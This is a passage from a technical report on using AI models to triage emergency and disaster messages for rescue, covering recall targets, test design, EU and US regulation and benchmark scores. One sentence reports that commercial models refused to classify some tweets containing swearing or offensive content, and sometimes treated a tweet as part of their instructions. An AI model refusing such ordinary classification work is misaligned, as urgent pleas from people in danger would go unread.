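In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the system had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and lowering the threshold changed these to 95% and 20%. On this larger day, the lower threshold forwards 15,000 more messages to catch 75 more urgent ones, or one urgent message in every 200. If a team would read 200 messages to avoid one miss, a cost ratio of 200, the two settings are equally good. A rescue team that would read 2,000 messages to avoid a miss should choose the lower threshold and find time for the extra 83 hours of reading. A recall target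 and a cost ratio therefore express the same preference, and if a specification contains both, somebody should check that they agree for the system on offer.

Two people at a time could handle thirty hours of reading a day if messages arrived evenly, but they arrive in bursts. In Kerrville, nearly a quarter of the calls that the two dispatchers answered came in a single hour. If the same share of the 5,450 forwarded messages arrived in one hour, there would be about 1,330 of them, or more than seven hours of reading, and it would take eight reviewers to keep up. Two reviewers would read 360 and leave about 970 unread at the end of the hour. If they read in order of arrival, any message that came in after the first four minutes would wait more than ten minutes, which is too late for the boat. The specification therefore needs a limit on forwarded messages in the busiest hour as well as a recall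 target, and that limit depends on how many reviewers will be on shift.

### How many urgent messages a test needs

Suppose the requirement for roof rescues is a miss rate below 1%, and the system misses nothing in a test. The strength of this evidence depends on how many urgent messages were in the test. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent urgent messages is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit on q is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is about 3/n.

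A system that misses none of 30 urgent test messages could still plausibly have a miss rate of up to 10%. Lowering that upper limit below 1% takes 299 urgent messages if the system misses none, about 475 if it misses one, and about 630 if it misses two.

A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would still fail a test that allows no misses in 300 urgent messages 78% of the time. If the vendor may retake the test until the system passes, a pass is very weak evidence that the system meets the requirement. The agency should fix the number of messages and the allowed misses in advance, and use new messages for any retest. A target of 95% recall is easier to demonstrate, because 59 urgent messages with no misses are enough, as are 300 with up to eight misses.

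Finding 300 urgent messages takes the most work. At a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample has to contain about 60,000 messages, which take 333 hours to label at 20 seconds each. Labelling only messages that contain words like "help", or only those the system forwarded, is faster but leaves out the messages the system is most likely to miss, such as a bare address and "water rising". Records of incidents that crews attended are a better source because staff can trace each incident back to the first message about it, although these records still leave out the people nobody reached.

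The formula also assumes independent messages. If 40 of the 300 are reposts of one plea, the test provides much less evidence than 300 independent messages would, so the agency should count separate incidents. The result applies only to messages like those in the test. SAPEA makes a similar point about flood forecasting, where a system that works in one river basin may fail in another. During a live event, the misses are among the discarded messages, and the agency can find them only by checking a sample of those.

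### Delay, languages, traceability and lost connections

Four more requirements belong in the specification. The figures here are examples that an agency should replace with its own.

| Requirement | Example wording | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A reviewer opens 95% of forwarded rescue messages within 5 minutes of arrival and all of them within 10 | Replay the busiest hour on record at full speed, with the usual staff, and compare timestamps |
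| Equal performance | Recall is at least 90% in every language and district the agency serves | Test each one separately, with native speakers writing the same messages in every language |
| Traceability | Every forwarded message, map point and reported figure opens the original message | Someone from outside the project traces 60 items picked at random, and all 60 must work |
| No network | Messages still reach reviewers during a 48-hour loss of the internet connection | Disconnect the system during an exercise and count the messages that go missing |

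Delay and recall are best measured together, by counting as a miss any message that a reviewer opens after its deadline. An average delay hides the longest waits, as it did in the 4636 project's figures. Timing should start when the message arrives and stop when a person opens it, because a vendor's figure for the model's response time leaves out the time spent in the queue.

A system can meet its target for overall recall and still handle one language badly. Suppose 450 of 500 urgent messages are in English and 50 are in Spanish. If the system misses 10 of the English messages and 15 of the Spanish ones, its overall recall is exactly 95%, which meets the target, but it has missed 30% of the Spanish messages. Setting a minimum recall for each language prevents this but multiplies the testing needed. With 100 urgent messages in each of two languages, measured recalls of 95% and 85% are consistent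 with a true gap of about 2 to 18 points. Having people write the same messages in both languages narrows this range, because each pair differs only in language. It also shows whether the system rates the same scenario differently depending on the language, as Llama 3.2 did in Ticona and Anastasopoulos's test.

Districts also need a different check, because a district whose phone masts are down sends few messages. The map or dashboard should show how many messages each district normally sends beside how many have arrived, so that planners don't assume a quiet district is safe.

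Traceability lets a reviewer check a claim in seconds and an inquiry reconstruct a decision months later. For each message, the log must record the original text, the arrival time and channel, the score and the threshold at the time, the exact prompt and model version, and the reviewer's name and decision. It needs the model version because the provider of a hosted model can replace it between one flood and the next. The log must also include discarded messages, because without them an inquiry can't establish whether the system ever received a message from a particular address.

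The 48 hours in the table match the outages in Türkiye. One fallback is a small model on a local machine, but the agency has to test it on the same messages as the main model. If Gemma 2 performed on the 100,000 messages as it did on requests in HumAID, it would forward about 18,000, take reviewers about 100 hours and still miss about 90 urgent messages. A simpler fallback is to show reviewers every message, unsorted, with a clear notice that sorting has stopped. A message should also go to a person when the model times out, refuses to answer or returns something the software can't read.

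### The EU AI Act

European Union law makes several of these requirements compulsory. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients.

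The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Under Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, it must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training and test data, write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Before supplying the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets these rules. The deployer, here the emergency service, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that is a public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first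 use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the current wording.

The Act doesn't set a minimum recall or a maximum delay, so the provider has to argue that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" for a rescue queue. An agency that has worked out its cost ratio and recall target is in a good position to judge that argument.

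*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the July 2026 amendments, delays these duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system already in service by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. But if it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is not obvious whether swapping in a new language model counts as a significant change, so an agency should ask its vendor before the swap.

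Point 5(d) does not clearly cover the sorting of social media posts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the meaning of an emergency call from EU telecoms law, under which an emergency communication is between a member of the public and the centre that first receives requests for emergency help. It can be a voice call, a text or a video. A text to 112, the European emergency number, therefore probably counts, but a public post addressed to nobody in particular probably doesn't.

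But point 5(d) also covers setting priorities for dispatch, whatever the input. The draft includes search and rescue organisations, and operations centres that manage disaster information, among the services that may count as emergency first response. A system that ranks posts so that a coordinator can decide where to send boats first therefore appears to be high-risk. Under the draft, software that processes social media feeds to detect a trending topic falls outside point 5(d) only if it has no link to dispatch. None of the draft's examples deals with ranking posts for rescue, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the companion document on general principles, makes clear that the examples aren't exhaustive. Classifying such a system as high-risk is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

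According to the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use falls under Annex III, so a system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. One example is software that flags life-threatening calls in a waiting queue while the call-taker decides what to do. Software that listens to a call for keywords suggesting a medical emergency is also high-risk, so a European centre couldn't treat a tool like Hamilton County's as lightly regulated. Transcription alone is not high-risk, even when it picks out keywords.

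Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The draft applies this exemption to a tool that shows an on-site commander where casualties are without evaluating who should come first. A tool that puts posts on a map unranked might qualify by analogy. A tool that ranks posts would be unlikely to qualify, because ranking is an evaluation. Splitting the pipeline into a filter, a classifier and a ranker doesn't help, because the Commission would assess them as one system if their joint output influences the decision. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

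An agency may also become a provider without meaning to. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) warns that a business that configures or fine-tunes a general-purpose model for an Annex III use may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. This could apply to an emergency service that writes its own prompt to rank incoming texts.

The guidelines were still a draft when the law firm Paul Weiss wrote about them, after the July amendments. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For a system that ranks posts, it is probably cheaper to assume the high-risk rules apply and build the logs and test records from the start than to reconstruct them later.

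Article 46 of the Act lets civil protection authorities start using a high-risk system that hasn't been through its conformity assessment when there is an imminent threat to life, as long as they request authorisation during or promptly after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its output. A volunteer group like the one behind afetharita is not a civil protection authority, so it would presumably need such an authority to take responsibility for the system.

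### US federal rules

US federal agencies work under a memorandum on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises them. Under the memorandum, a use is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. The translation category is relevant to any pipeline that translates messages before sorting them.

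For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real-world outcomes, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train its operators and provide human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also offer people a route to human review where appropriate and collect feedback from users and the public. An agency that can't inspect the inner workings of a vendor's model has to test it by sending it queries and examining the output, as in the tests described above. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

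Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, of the 28 agencies its journalists contacted, some had complied and others had reclassified uses as not high-impact, so the requirement no longer applied to them. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, had not posted an updated inventory of its AI uses.

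Whether a tool counts as high-impact depends largely on how an agency reads "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI output in hiring generally isn't a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), many agencies have used similar reasoning for other systems, concluding that a tool which doesn't make the decision itself isn't high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a tool can still have a large effect on the outcome.

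In triage, the argument has some force for forwarded messages, because a reviewer independently checks each one. Nobody checks the discarded messages, so the model's output is the whole basis of the decision for the people who sent them. By the personnel office's own test, a system that discards messages unread should count as high-impact. There is a better case for exempting a system that only reorders a queue that staff read to the end.

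The memorandum binds only federal agencies. Most American centres that now use AI on emergency lines belong to counties and cities, so unless a state law or grant condition adds requirements, a 911 centre has to write its requirements for recall, delay and logs into the purchase contract.

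## Choosing a model and reading its test scores

An agency can use a recall target and a workload limit to choose a model only if it can convert published test scores into the same terms. Most of those scores come from sorting old tweets into topics, which is a different task from finding pleas for rescue. The usual candidates are a small model the agency trains on labelled crisis messages, a small open model that follows written instructions and runs on the agency's own computers, and a large commercial model the agency uses over the internet.

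### What speaks for each option

A trained classifier usually agrees best with the people who labelled its examples. *HumAID* (Alam, Qazi and colleagues, 2021) compares several classifiers trained on its tweets by weighted F1, which averages the scores of all categories and gives large categories more weight. A support vector machine, a 1990s method that works from counts of words and phrases, scored 0.731, and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored 0.760. On almost the same tweets, Han and colleagues later got 0.793 from their fine-tuned Llama 3.1, but only 0.423 from the same model working from instructions, well below the support vector machine. The support vector machine also runs on an office computer without a network and gives every message a score that the operator can set a threshold on, but it needs labelled messages in each language the agency serves.

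Semi-supervised training reduces the need for labelled messages, because a small model learns from a few of them and many unlabelled ones. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, Ativo, Balasubramaniyam and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to guide this training on ten of the HumAID disasters. In some cases the small models outperformed very large ones that were given only instructions.

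A small open model run locally is ready in the first hour, keeps every message in the building, and stays the same until the agency replaces it. Its weakness is accuracy, and editing the prompt can make that worse. When Han and colleagues added hand-picked examples to their prompt, accuracy fell from 41.8% to 32.7%. Randomly drawn examples covering the different categories raised it to 50.5%, and examples chosen for their similarity to each new tweet raised it to 64.1%. An agency that adds a few typical pleas for help to its prompt therefore has to test the result. It can also fine-tune a local model fairly cheaply. Han and colleagues used a single graphics card, and a compressed version of their model kept 99.4% of the accuracy with half the memory.

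Large commercial models need no labelled data either. *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models* (McDaniel, Scheele and Liu, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on CrisisBench, which merges several older sets of crisis tweets. On whether a tweet contained useful information about a disaster, GPT-4o did best of the three, with a weighted F1 of 0.828, against 0.883 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. With 16 detailed categories, the commercial models fell much further behind trained ones. This appears to be the comparison that *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* cites as a win for language models over trained methods, although the trained models scored higher.

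Classifying messages with GPT-4 costs little compared with having people read them. Han and colleagues paid about $3.50 to have it classify 300 tweets, which took nine minutes. At that rate, 100,000 messages would cost around $1,170, while people would need 556 hours to read them. GPT-4 would take 50 hours to classify them one at a time, so the service has to accept many requests at once.

The need for a working connection is more serious, and so is sending people's names and addresses to an outside company. McDaniel and colleagues also found that commercial models refused to classify a few tweets containing foul language, hate speech or pornographic material. In other cases a model returned a broken format or treated the tweet as part of its instructions. The researchers left these failures, only about ten per model, out of the scores. But a person trapped by a flood may well swear, so an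 agency's own test should count every refusal of an urgent message as a miss.

### HumAID and what its labels measure

Most of the recent scores come from the HumAID dataset, and the way Alam and colleagues built it affects what those scores mean. They started with 24.9 million tweets that contained keywords for 19 disasters. They kept English tweets that seemed to come from the affected areas, then used an older classifier to remove those that looked irrelevant. They also removed near-duplicates and tweets of fewer than three words. They sampled 109,612 of the remaining tweets, spread across the categories, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. Usually three people judged each tweet, and at least two-thirds of them had to choose the same label. About 70% of the tweets met that threshold.

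The result was 77,196 tweets in ten categories plus "don't know or can't judge". Molek and colleagues give the total as 77,484, which may be a misprint of 76,484, the number Alam and colleagues used in their experiments after removing very rare categories. The difference is too small to change any result.

Removing the tweets that people disagreed about probably made the test easier than real work, since a live system has to sort those messages too. The older classifier may also have removed messages like the Mill Street plea, which a new model should be tested on. On the other hand, HumAID has few of the easily rejected jokes and advertisements that are common in a live stream.

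Even after this selection, the labels are very noisy. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Han and colleagues give the example "We urgently need food and water. Red Cross is coming to help." The human label is "requests or urgent needs", but both their fine-tuned model and GPT-4 chose the rescue and donation category. This confusion accounts for 130 errors on a test set with only about 520 requests. An agency could recover those messages by having reviewers read both categories, but the rescue and donation category holds 28% of the dataset.

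McDaniel and colleagues measured how much noisy labels can distort a score. They judged 75 tweets that either the dataset or Claude had labeled "affected individual", without knowing which of them had chosen the label. Claude and the dataset agreed on 13% of the tweets. The researchers agreed with Claude on 76% and with the dataset on only 29%. On "caution and advice", however, they agreed with the dataset more often than with Claude, 61% against 48%. A low score can therefore come from the model, the labels or both, and somebody has to read the disagreements to find out which.

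Even a perfect score on HumAID would not show that a model can triage reliably, because the dataset labels tweets by topic rather than urgency. On its Hugging Face page, the example for "injured or dead people" is a news item about a rising death toll, which no rescue crew could act on.

The Incident Streams task resembles triage more closely than HumAID does. It belongs to TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Alam and colleagues describe its 2018 dataset as 19,784 tweets with labels for actionable information and for how critical that information is. Recent tests of language models have mostly used HumAID, so there are fewer current scores for Incident Streams.

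The models may also have been trained on the test tweets and their labels. Alam and colleagues offer 47,868 of the tweets as an open download and ask people to fill in a form for the other 29,328. The copy on Hugging Face stores each tweet's text and label in the same record, so a language model trained on web data after 2021 could have learned from both. Researchers could look for signs of this by comparing a model's scores on the open and restricted parts, although other copies may be in circulation and the two parts may differ in difficulty. An agency can avoid the problem by testing on its own messages, written after the model's release and never posted publicly.

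### Seven models on one laptop

Molek and colleagues (November 2026) ran the most thorough recent test of small local models. They used a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, because a team in the field may lose its connection or need it for incoming messages. They tested seven open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each compressed to fit in that memory: Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Mistral, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Each model had to assign every tweet to one of the ten categories, with no training on the task.

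Qwen3 had the highest F1 in every category except infrastructure damage. It scored 0.894 for injured or dead people but only 0.394 for requests or urgent needs. Han and colleagues attribute the high scores for casualties to the distinctive words in such tweets. "Dead" and "injured" are easy to recognize, while people ask for help in many different ways.

All seven models had higher recall than precision on requests. Gemma 2 was an extreme case, with recall of 0.819 and precision of 0.090. A broad definition of a request would produce this pattern, but Molek and colleagues do not establish the cause.

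The test didn't measure speed or power consumption. To keep up with 100,000 messages a day, a laptop has to process one every 0.86 seconds, day and night, and faster during a burst. Each model also had to write out its reasoning before the label, which takes longer than writing the label alone. An agency should time a candidate model on its own hardware before treating it as a fallback.

### From a test score to a day's reading

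Gemma 2's 9.0% precision on HumAID won't hold in a stream where urgent messages are rarer. Recall and the false-positive rate transfer better, and readers can calculate the false-positive rate from the published figures.

Alam and colleagues count 2,619 requests among the 77,196 tweets, or 3.4%. Gemma 2 had a recall of 0.819, so it found about 2,145 of them. Its precision was 9.0%, so it must have labelled about 23,800 tweets as requests, about 21,700 of them wrongly. That is about 29% of the 74,577 tweets that weren't requests, which is its false-positive rate.

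On the earlier day of 100,000 messages, 500 of them urgent, a model with the same rates forwards about 410 urgent messages and 28,900 others. Precision falls from 9.0% to 1.4%, so reviewers read about 70 messages for each urgent one.

These estimates depend on the count of requests, and Molek and colleagues list only 1,651 in the second part of their study. That count would give a false-positive rate of 18%, a load of about 18,300 messages and a precision of 2.2%. But their counts for casualties and infrastructure damage are also well below those in HumAID, so the second part probably used only some of the tweets. The larger count is therefore the better guide to the first part, and it raises the estimate for a fallback on Gemma 2 from about 100 reviewer hours a day to about 160.

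The same method works for the scores Han and colleagues published for Llama 3.1. They give only an F1 of 0.62 on requests for their fine-tuned model, so its row assumes precision and recall were both 0.62.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Forwarded per 100,000 | Urgent messages missed, of 500 | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, instructions only | 82% | 29% | 29,300 | 90 | 1.4% | 163 |
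| Llama 3.1, instructions only | 68% | 21% | 21,700 | 158 | 1.6% | 120 |
| Llama 3.1, similar examples in the prompt | 61% | 7% | 7,300 | 196 | 4% | 41 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 62% | 1.4% | 1,700 | 190 | 19% | 9 |

None of these systems comes near a recall of 95%. The fine-tuned model left people far fewer messages to read than the instructed version of the same model, but it also found fewer requests. The rise in F1 score from about 0.18 to 0.62 therefore mostly reflects the lighter workload. The fine-tuned model might reach a higher recall with a lower threshold, but testing this requires its score for each message, which the published figures don't include.

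Which messages are worth reading depends on how many the reviewers would read to avoid missing an urgent one. If they would read 200, the messages that Gemma 2 forwards are worth reading, but its discards, which contain about one urgent message in 780, are not. A rescue team that would read 2,000 should read the discards as well, so it can use the model only to decide which messages to read first.

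These are estimates, because a live stream may contain more obvious junk than HumAID and produce fewer false alarms. The "urgent" messages in the test also include requests of every kind, even appeals for money. The calculation is still much safer than applying the F1 score or the overall average directly to a live stream. Requests make up so little of HumAID that a model that never found one would lose only about two points of weighted F1.

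### Scoring messages by the details they state

In the second part of their study, Molek and colleagues scored the sorted tweets from 0 to 6 for the details each one stated, as described earlier. The score is based on ETHANE, the format Britain's emergency services use to report an incident. It has no separate question about which emergency services should attend, because the tweet's category is used instead. Only tweets that reach a chosen cut-off go to a reviewer.

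Gemma 3 did best at finding the most detailed requests, and the other categories were harder. At a cut-off of four, it forwarded 97 of the 1,651 requests, including 16 of the 18 that had at least four details.

| Category | Tweets | Tweets with four or more details | Model | Detailed tweets found | Tweets forwarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or urgent needs | 1,651 | 18 | Gemma 3 | 16 | 97 |
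| Injured or dead people | 4,236 | 382 | Gemma 3 | 355 | 2,017 |
| Injured or dead people | 4,236 | 382 | Qwen3 | 291 | 844 |
| Infrastructure damage | 6,045 | 377 | Gemma 3 | 301 | 1,241 |
| Infrastructure damage | 6,045 | 377 | Qwen3 | 123 | 242 |

Finding 16 of 18 messages is a recall of 89%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 99%, so the model could plausibly miss a third of such messages. At a cut-off of three, Gemma 3 found 151 of 159, with an interval of roughly 90% to 98%, and forwarded 642 messages.

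The reference scores were also checked only lightly. GPT-4o answered the six questions for every tweet, and Molek and colleagues treated its answers as correct. The first author, who had helped design the questions, checked these answers alone by scoring 60 tweets by hand, 20 from each category, and agreed with GPT-4o on 356 of 360 answers. If the 20 requests were a random sample, there is about an 80% chance that they included none of the 18 detailed requests. Agreement is also easier when most of the right answers are "not stated", as about 80% are for requests.

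Molek and colleagues report a 94% cut in workload for requests, which means their filter sets aside 94% of the tweets that people had labelled as requests. They note that the filter's score gives equal weight to all six details, even though responders may be unable to act without a location, and that they haven't shown that tweets with high scores are usable. They also tested the filter separately from the model that finds requests, using tweets labelled by people. If a model found 82% of requests and the filter kept 89% of the detailed ones, with independent errors, only 73% of the detailed requests would get through both steps. The score would do less harm if it were used to prompt follow-up questions. A request with no location could trigger a reply asking for one, and a person would still read the request.

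### Finding the place

HumAID labels whole tweets, so a system that needs an address has to learn from other data. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) adds labels for individual names and places within disaster tweets, so one model can learn to find them and classify the event together. *Extracting Disaster Impacts* compared language models with conventional name-finding software at picking out every place a tweet mentions. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.86, against 0.81 for spaCy, the best of the conventional tools.

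Much of that lead came from software that removed any place the model listed that didn't appear in the tweet, or that appeared there fewer times than the model listed it. With one example in the prompt, this check raised precision from 0.68 to 0.80, while recall fell from 0.93 to 0.92. Any agency can add it at almost no cost. It catches invented places, but it can't catch a place that appears in the tweet but is the wrong answer.

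A tweet may name the damaged canal, the dam that feeds it, the town and the province, but responders need to know which of these places is in trouble. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on this harder task barely changed its F1, which went from 0.73 to 0.74. Precision rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but recall fell from 0.83 to 0.70, so the fine-tuned model missed 30% of the affected places, compared with 17% before. The gain in precision may justify this for a damage map, but probably not for sending boats, as long as a person checks each place first.

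The tweets in this test came from the categories for casualties, damage and missing people. The researchers left out requests, so the scores don't cover the messages in which a precise address matters most. The test also didn't include turning place names into coordinates.

### Whether confidence can rank messages

An agency with few reviewers needs a usable confidence score from the model so it can sort messages by their chance of being urgent. For a local model, software can read the probability the model assigns to its chosen label. Han and colleagues used this probability and found that fine-tuning made it less informative. Before fine-tuning, their model's average confidence was 0.981 on correct answers and 0.858 on wrong ones. Afterwards, it was 0.973 on wrong answers, only 0.016 lower than on correct ones. A rule that sends a message to a person whenever confidence is below 0.9 would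 miss most of the fine-tuned model's errors.

That result doesn't rule out ranking, because scores between 0.97 and 0.99 could still be in the right order. But these scores measure the model's confidence in whichever label it picked, and a triage queue needs to be sorted by the probability that each message is a request. That probability may be 2% for a message the model labels "rescue and donation" with 0.97 confidence.

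A commercial model may return only text, so the prompt has to ask for a likelihood. McDaniel and colleagues asked for one for each of their 16 categories, adding up to 1, but scored only the top-ranked label, so their results don't show whether the likelihoods were accurate. Ties are also likely to be a problem, because if a model gives 300 messages the same likelihood of 0.9, their order within the queue is arbitrary.

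The direct test is to sort a labelled set of messages by score and count the urgent ones among the top messages that reviewers have capacity to read. If reviewers can read 100 out of 1,000 messages, and 18 of the 20 urgent messages are in the top 100, recall at the agency's capacity is 90%. This test doesn't assume that the scores are calibrated, and it works for any model that gives each message a numerical score.

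### How current the evidence is

Published tests lag well behind the models on sale. The commercial models that McDaniel and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer models of the same kind are much more capable. There seems to be no published HumAID or CrisisBench score for any of the leading commercial models of late 2026. *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers* reports the nearest test, in which GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated transcripts of emergency calls by how critical they were. The models used the ABCDE scheme, which medical staff use to check airway, breathing, circulation, disability (mainly consciousness) and exposure. This task is closer to triage than sorting tweets by topic, but a transcript usually contains a call-taker's questions and the caller's answers, which a single post lacks.

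Newer models would probably sort crisis messages better than GPT-4o did. The size of the improvement is hard to predict from HumAID because its labellers disagreed with each other, which limits the score that even an excellent model can reach. The weak results for small local models are not a reason for an agency to rule out large ones.

The easiest way to choose is to run the candidates on the same few hundred urgent messages and compare which ones they miss. Suppose that, out of 300, one model misses 12 and another misses 20, and that eight of the misses are the same messages. Only the other 16 help to distinguish the models, and the first missed four of them while the second missed 12. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the evidence favours the first model but isn't strong. Staff can read all 16 messages in a few minutes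 and see whether either model tends to miss a particular kind of request, such as one that gives only an address or is written in Spanish.

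## Testing for a disaster unlike the earlier ones

Those 300 messages come from past disasters, and the next one will differ from them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. An agency can't prevent this difference, but it can estimate beforehand how many additional urgent messages a system will miss in a disaster that wasn't in the data used to build or test it.

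### What can change

The examples in this table are invented.

| What differs | Message in the new disaster | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "Can't breathe, whole street is coughing", after a chemical plant explosion | A classifier trained on storms finds no familiar words and discards it |
| Place | "The wash is over the road and we can't get out", from Arizona, where a wash is a dry stream bed | The model reads "wash" as laundry |
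| Language or dialect | A plea in Hindi typed in Latin letters | The model gives a low rating or no usable answer |
| Platform | "Yes, still here, 3 of us", a text replying to an earlier one | The message looks irrelevant without the one before it |
| Phase | "Still no power, insulin is warm", on day nine | A model tuned on the first two days files it as damage to the grid |
| Unforeseen need | "Dialysis centre shut, Dad's last session was Friday" | No category fits, so it goes into a leftover one that nobody reads |

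Researchers classify tests by how much the test messages differ from the training messages. *CrisisTS* (Meunier, Benamara and colleagues, 2025) calls a test "on-event" if the model trained on messages from the same disaster, "out-of-event" if the disaster is new but its type is familiar, and "out-of-type" if the type is also new. It cites several studies in which models scored much lower on sudden crises, such as explosions, building collapses and terrorist attacks, than on crises that weather forecasts can predict.

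A classifier can also do poorly on the type of disaster it was trained on. *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis* (2020) describes a classifier trained on tweets from Hurricane Dorian to separate informative tweets from uninformative ones. It correctly classified 82% of the tweets from floods in Sri Lanka, but only 54% of those from Hurricane Harvey and 60% of those from Hurricane Maria. Part of the gap comes from the labels, since an agency that reuses labelled data also adopts its definition of "informative". The Dorian labels counted a tweet as informative only if it was about humanitarian help, and at least one of the classifier's "errors" on the other storms was correct by that definition.

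Location can affect a classifier's performance even within one worldwide event. In *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Seeberger and Riedhammer trained a classifier on tweets from many crises, including three regional sets about COVID-19. The classifier did worse on COVID-19 than on any other event type tested, which they attributed to regional differences.

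There is much less evidence about changes in platform or disaster phase. The big public datasets consist of tweets, mostly in English, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can handle texts to a hotline or transcribed calls. No dataset can contain a need that nobody foresaw, so for such needs an agency can only test what the system does with messages that fit none of its categories.

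### Why a random split overstates performance

Developers often shuffle all their labelled messages, train a classifier on four-fifths and test it on the rest. Suppose the messages include tweets from an invented Hurricane Ada, and many of the pleas for rescue carry the hashtag #AdaSOS or name the district of Eastbank. The classifier learns that these words signal a plea, and it scores well because the same words appear in the test tweets. When the next hurricane hits another city, nobody writes #AdaSOS, and the classifier has to rely on whatever else it learned.

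Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, found signs that a BERT classifier had overfit to the disasters in its training data. For those disasters, its internal representations of tweets separated the categories very well, better than those of a version the researchers had designed to ignore event-specific words. But the redesigned version scored higher on new disasters.

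Copies make the problem worse. If one plea gets 40 reposts, a random split will almost certainly put some in training and others in the test, so the model is tested on a plea whose answer was in its training data. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) treats near-copies as the same kind of leak and removes training posts that closely match a test post.

*Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) reports results from testing one model in two ways on a collection of Twitter rumours about news events. With a random split, the model's F1 was 77.4 out of 100. When the test events were absent from training, its F1 was 37.5 points lower, at about 40. An agency that relied on the random-split result would have expected nearly twice the F1 that the model achieved on new events.

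The drop is probably smaller for disaster categories than for rumours, because people ask for water in similar words everywhere, while each rumour has its own subject. BERT scored 0.686 in Seeberger and colleagues' test on new HumAID disasters. RoBERTa scored 0.76 or 0.78, depending on the source, on the standard split, where every disaster supplies both training and test tweets. The gap of seven to nine points doesn't measure the drop, because the tests used different models, averages and category lists.

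### The event-disjoint test

An event-disjoint test uses disasters whose messages were not included in training or tuning. It takes more care than a random split, mostly because information from a test disaster can leak into development in many ways.

1. Sort the messages by disaster. Treat a storm that hits two countries, or an earthquake and its aftershocks, as one event, because the messages share names and reposts.
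2. Put the events in date order and keep the latest for the test. This imitates real use, in which a system built on the past meets the future.
3. Use separate events for training, for choosing between models or prompts, for setting the threshold, and for the final test.
4. Remove every message that is a copy or near-copy of one in another group. News reports and old photographs circulate again in later disasters.
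5. Freeze the model, the prompt and the threshold.
6. Run the test once and report recall, the false-positive rate and the number of urgent messages for each event separately, as well as overall.

Zhou and Zhan followed the third step when they calibrated software for spotting machine-written posts. They took 1,500 sets of texts from 42 events, none of which appeared in their final test, and divided them by event into 900 for training, 300 for choosing a model and 300 for setting thresholds. A written record confirms that no event appears in two groups, and a buyer can ask a vendor for the same kind of record. They also drew messages roughly in proportion to the size of each event, so that a few small and unusual disasters couldn't pull the threshold away from the value that suits most disasters.

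The fifth step is easy to violate with an instructed model, because editing a prompt doesn't feel like training. If a developer reads the errors from a test flood and adds a sentence to the prompt to fix them, that flood has become tuning data, and the model's next score on it will be too high. Test events that happened after the model's release also rule out the risk that its training data included reports about them.

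Seeberger and colleagues ran the test on three collections of tweets. CrisisLex, the only one not discussed earlier in this report, covers 26 crises with about 1,000 tweets each. The table gives F1 averaged over categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

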